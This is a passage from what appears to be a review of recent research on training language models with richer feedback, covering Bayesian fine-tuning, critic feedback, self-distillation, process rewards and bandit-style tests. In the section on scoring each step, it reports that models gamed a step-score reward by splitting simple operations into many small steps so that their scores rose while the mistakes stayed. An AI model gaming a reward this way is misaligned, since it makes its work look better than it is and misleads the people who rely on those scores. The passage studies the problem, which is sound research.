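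| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the program's guesses than from the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. In the first round, the user's choice depends on preferences the assistant can't know, so a model that imitates correct choices is learning from something it can't predict, but the program's guess depends only on the evidence so far. The result resembles that of Howson's experiment, in which people who saw calculated answers did better than those who saw noisy outcomes, although Qiu and colleagues used imitation rather than rewards.

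People who played the assistant for some of the same users improved from 39% to 47% over the five rounds. They had no comparable training, so this doesn't show whether people would also learn better from Bayesian guesses.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) examined what the Gemma models had learned. The model trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct choices. Its uncertainty also followed the program's more closely (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30). When the researchers copied its internal estimates of the user's preferences into the other model, that model's agreement with the program rose but remained below that of the model trained on guesses. Better estimates therefore explain only part of the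 advantage, and the rest seems to come from how the model uses them.

Writing such a program requires a complete description of the task, which nobody has for an election. Qiu and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the trained models also did better at recommending hotels and real products. A full Bayesian program for the products would be hard to write. Training on a simple, fully understood task may therefore teach models a skill they can use on other tasks.

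### Explaining what went wrong

A score of 0 doesn't show a model where its mistake was. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the Llama model solved only 5.8% of a set of logic puzzles called Knights and Knaves before training. At that rate, 62% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal.

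Song and colleagues had a much larger model criticize each of the Llama model's answers, and the Llama model then tried again. One method trained the Llama model to produce the revised answer from the original question, without the criticism. It calculated each revision's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the first attempts from the revision's reward. If two of eight first attempts succeed and all eight revisions do, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Comparing the revisions with one another would have given each an advantage of zero. A second method trained the model to predict the criticism.

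The table shows the share of questions that the model answered correctly on its first try, with no criticism available:

| Test | Before training | GRPO with rewards only | Learning from revisions | Predicting criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

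To test whether the content of the criticism mattered, the researchers replaced it with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked much less well. Because the rest of the method stayed the same, this comparison comes closest here to testing task information against outcome feedback. But the critic was a 235-billion-parameter model and the learner had 8 billion, so the criticism may have contained knowledge that the smaller model could not have gained from its own attempts. The gains on MATH-500 were also far smaller than those on the puzzles.

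Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid the need for a stronger critic. Their model writes a program, and the computer returns an error message, such as one for dividing by zero. The training program then recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen that message first. The advantage for each word is

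log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

If the feedback lowers a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the word's advantage is log(0.1) = −2.3. Words whose probability the feedback doesn't change have an advantage of zero. GRPO instead gives every word in an answer the same advantage.

On 131 competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO, which the researchers ran without dividing by the standard deviation. A version of the method that averaged the advantages over each answer also beat GRPO, so the gain did not come only from assigning credit word by word.

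Error messages alone don't seem to explain the gain either. After 60 training steps, the model scored 39.9% with error messages, 42.6% with a correct solution from its own group of answers, and 48.3% with both. GRPO can use correct solutions too, but only by rewarding them. Part of the benefit therefore came from making better use of outcomes the model already had.

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage estimates are biased, though they expect the estimates to vary less than GRPO's. The bias depends on how well the model can recognize its own mistakes. With a weaker model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method did worse than GRPO.

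Neither of these experiments used random outcomes. A division by zero is a real fault in a program, but a forecast can fail even when the reasoning behind it is sound. A critic who knows the result might blame the reasoning for bad luck, and the model would then learn from the same noise, presented as a persuasive criticism. A critic who judged the reasoning without seeing the result would avoid this.

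### Scoring each step

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores the steps that lead to it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) defines the process reward as the share of steps that are correct, and blends the two:

Reward = λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

If four of five steps are correct but the final answer is wrong, the process reward is 0.8 and the outcome reward is 0. With λ at 0.5, the combined reward is 0.4, so the model gets some credit for reasoning that was mostly right.

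*ScalePRM* (2025) compared several ways of using step scores to train a model in mathematics. The best one averaged 44.0% on three tests, against 41.13% for a version that used only the checking model's final verdict. Another method that used step scores reached 41.19%, so the scores helped only when the training used them well. The best method's lead is not large, because two of the tests were AIME competitions with 30 questions each, and one more correct answer on either would raise a simple average of the three tests by 1.1 points.

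The worst method gave the average step score a weight of 40%, and models learned to exploit it by splitting simple operations into many small steps. An answer with four correct steps and one mistake has an average step score of 0.8. If the model splits each correct step into five, the answer has 20 correct steps out of 21, and the score rises to 0.95 even though the mistake remains.

*VeriGate* (2026) cautions that step scorers are usually trained models, which can be biased and which other models can learn to exploit. A trustworthy check of the final answer is more reliable, though less informative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that step scores are harder to collect.

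Step scores could be more valuable when outcomes are random, because a reviewer can check whether a forecaster used the right base rate without waiting for the event. But the evidence from *ScalePRM* comes from mathematics, where a perfect check of the final answer would leave no noise for step scores to remove.

### Truthful feedback can mislead

Richer feedback can do harm, even when accurate, if the training method uses it incorrectly. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied a model that predicts what might happen after an action, such as pushing an object. Its probabilities were close to the truth at first. The researchers then trained it on comparisons from a truthful judge, using a standard formula for learning from preferences.

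This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur in the situation described. The model overestimated the danger and rejected safe actions. Training on actual outcomes, or using a method that accounted for how the judge made its comparisons, moved at most 1.4 points onto such outcomes. The experiment shows that this failure is possible, but not how common it is.

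### Showing models random outcomes in a prompt

Another way to test how language models handle chance is to show a model a series of random outcomes and see what it does next. These tests don't change the model's parameters, so they measure how it responds to the outcomes it has been shown, not what it would learn from rewards.

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options for 100 rounds, and showed them both options' payoffs after each round. The models chose the option with the higher payoff in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the format, compared with 67% for people.

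In one task, option A paid 6 points in half of the rounds and option B paid 9 in the other half, so B paid 1.5 points more per round on average, although the two options won equally often. The models chose B in 50% to 61% of rounds, and people chose it in 65%. Choosing whichever option won the last round can look like probability matching, as win-stay, lose-shift can in people.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found nearly the opposite. They tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on two options that paid off 75% and 25% of the time, and showed the models only the result of the option they chose. At the least random settings, the models chose the better option 95% to 98% of the time, above the 75% expected from matching. They switched after only 1% to 10% of losses.

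The better option was always the one called X, and the models almost always started with X, so this apparent learning may only be a tendency to keep repeating one choice. When both options gave a reward 25% of the time, the models still chose the same option at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of runs, while people in an earlier study had split their choices about evenly.

The two experiments used different models and gave different feedback. A loss alone doesn't show whether switching would have helped, but seeing that the other option had a better outcome gives a model an obvious reason to switch. Neither team tested whether the feedback explains the difference in results. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) also found marked differences between models in a coin-flipping task, so there may be no single pattern to explain.

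*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that models gave to heads after a series of flips. The probabilities moved towards the coin's true bias, but recent flips counted for more. In the best-fitting formula, each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a number γ, which gives the model an effective memory of about 1/(1 − γ) flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, γ was 0.88 (about eight flips) before training to follow instructions and 0.47 (about two) afterwards. Gemma 2's memory also shortened after this training, but Mistral's grew longer.

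Some forgetting was sensible because the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through the series. But a memory of two flips is far too short for a coin that changed only once in 100 flips.

Gupta and colleagues also tried stating the coin's bias in the prompt. This had little effect on models without instruction training, which kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Instruction-trained models did slightly better. Showing as few as three sample flips improved the probabilities significantly. For these models, outcomes worked better than a description of the task, the reverse of the usual result with people. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and good studies of how current reasoning models respond to random sequences seem to be lacking.
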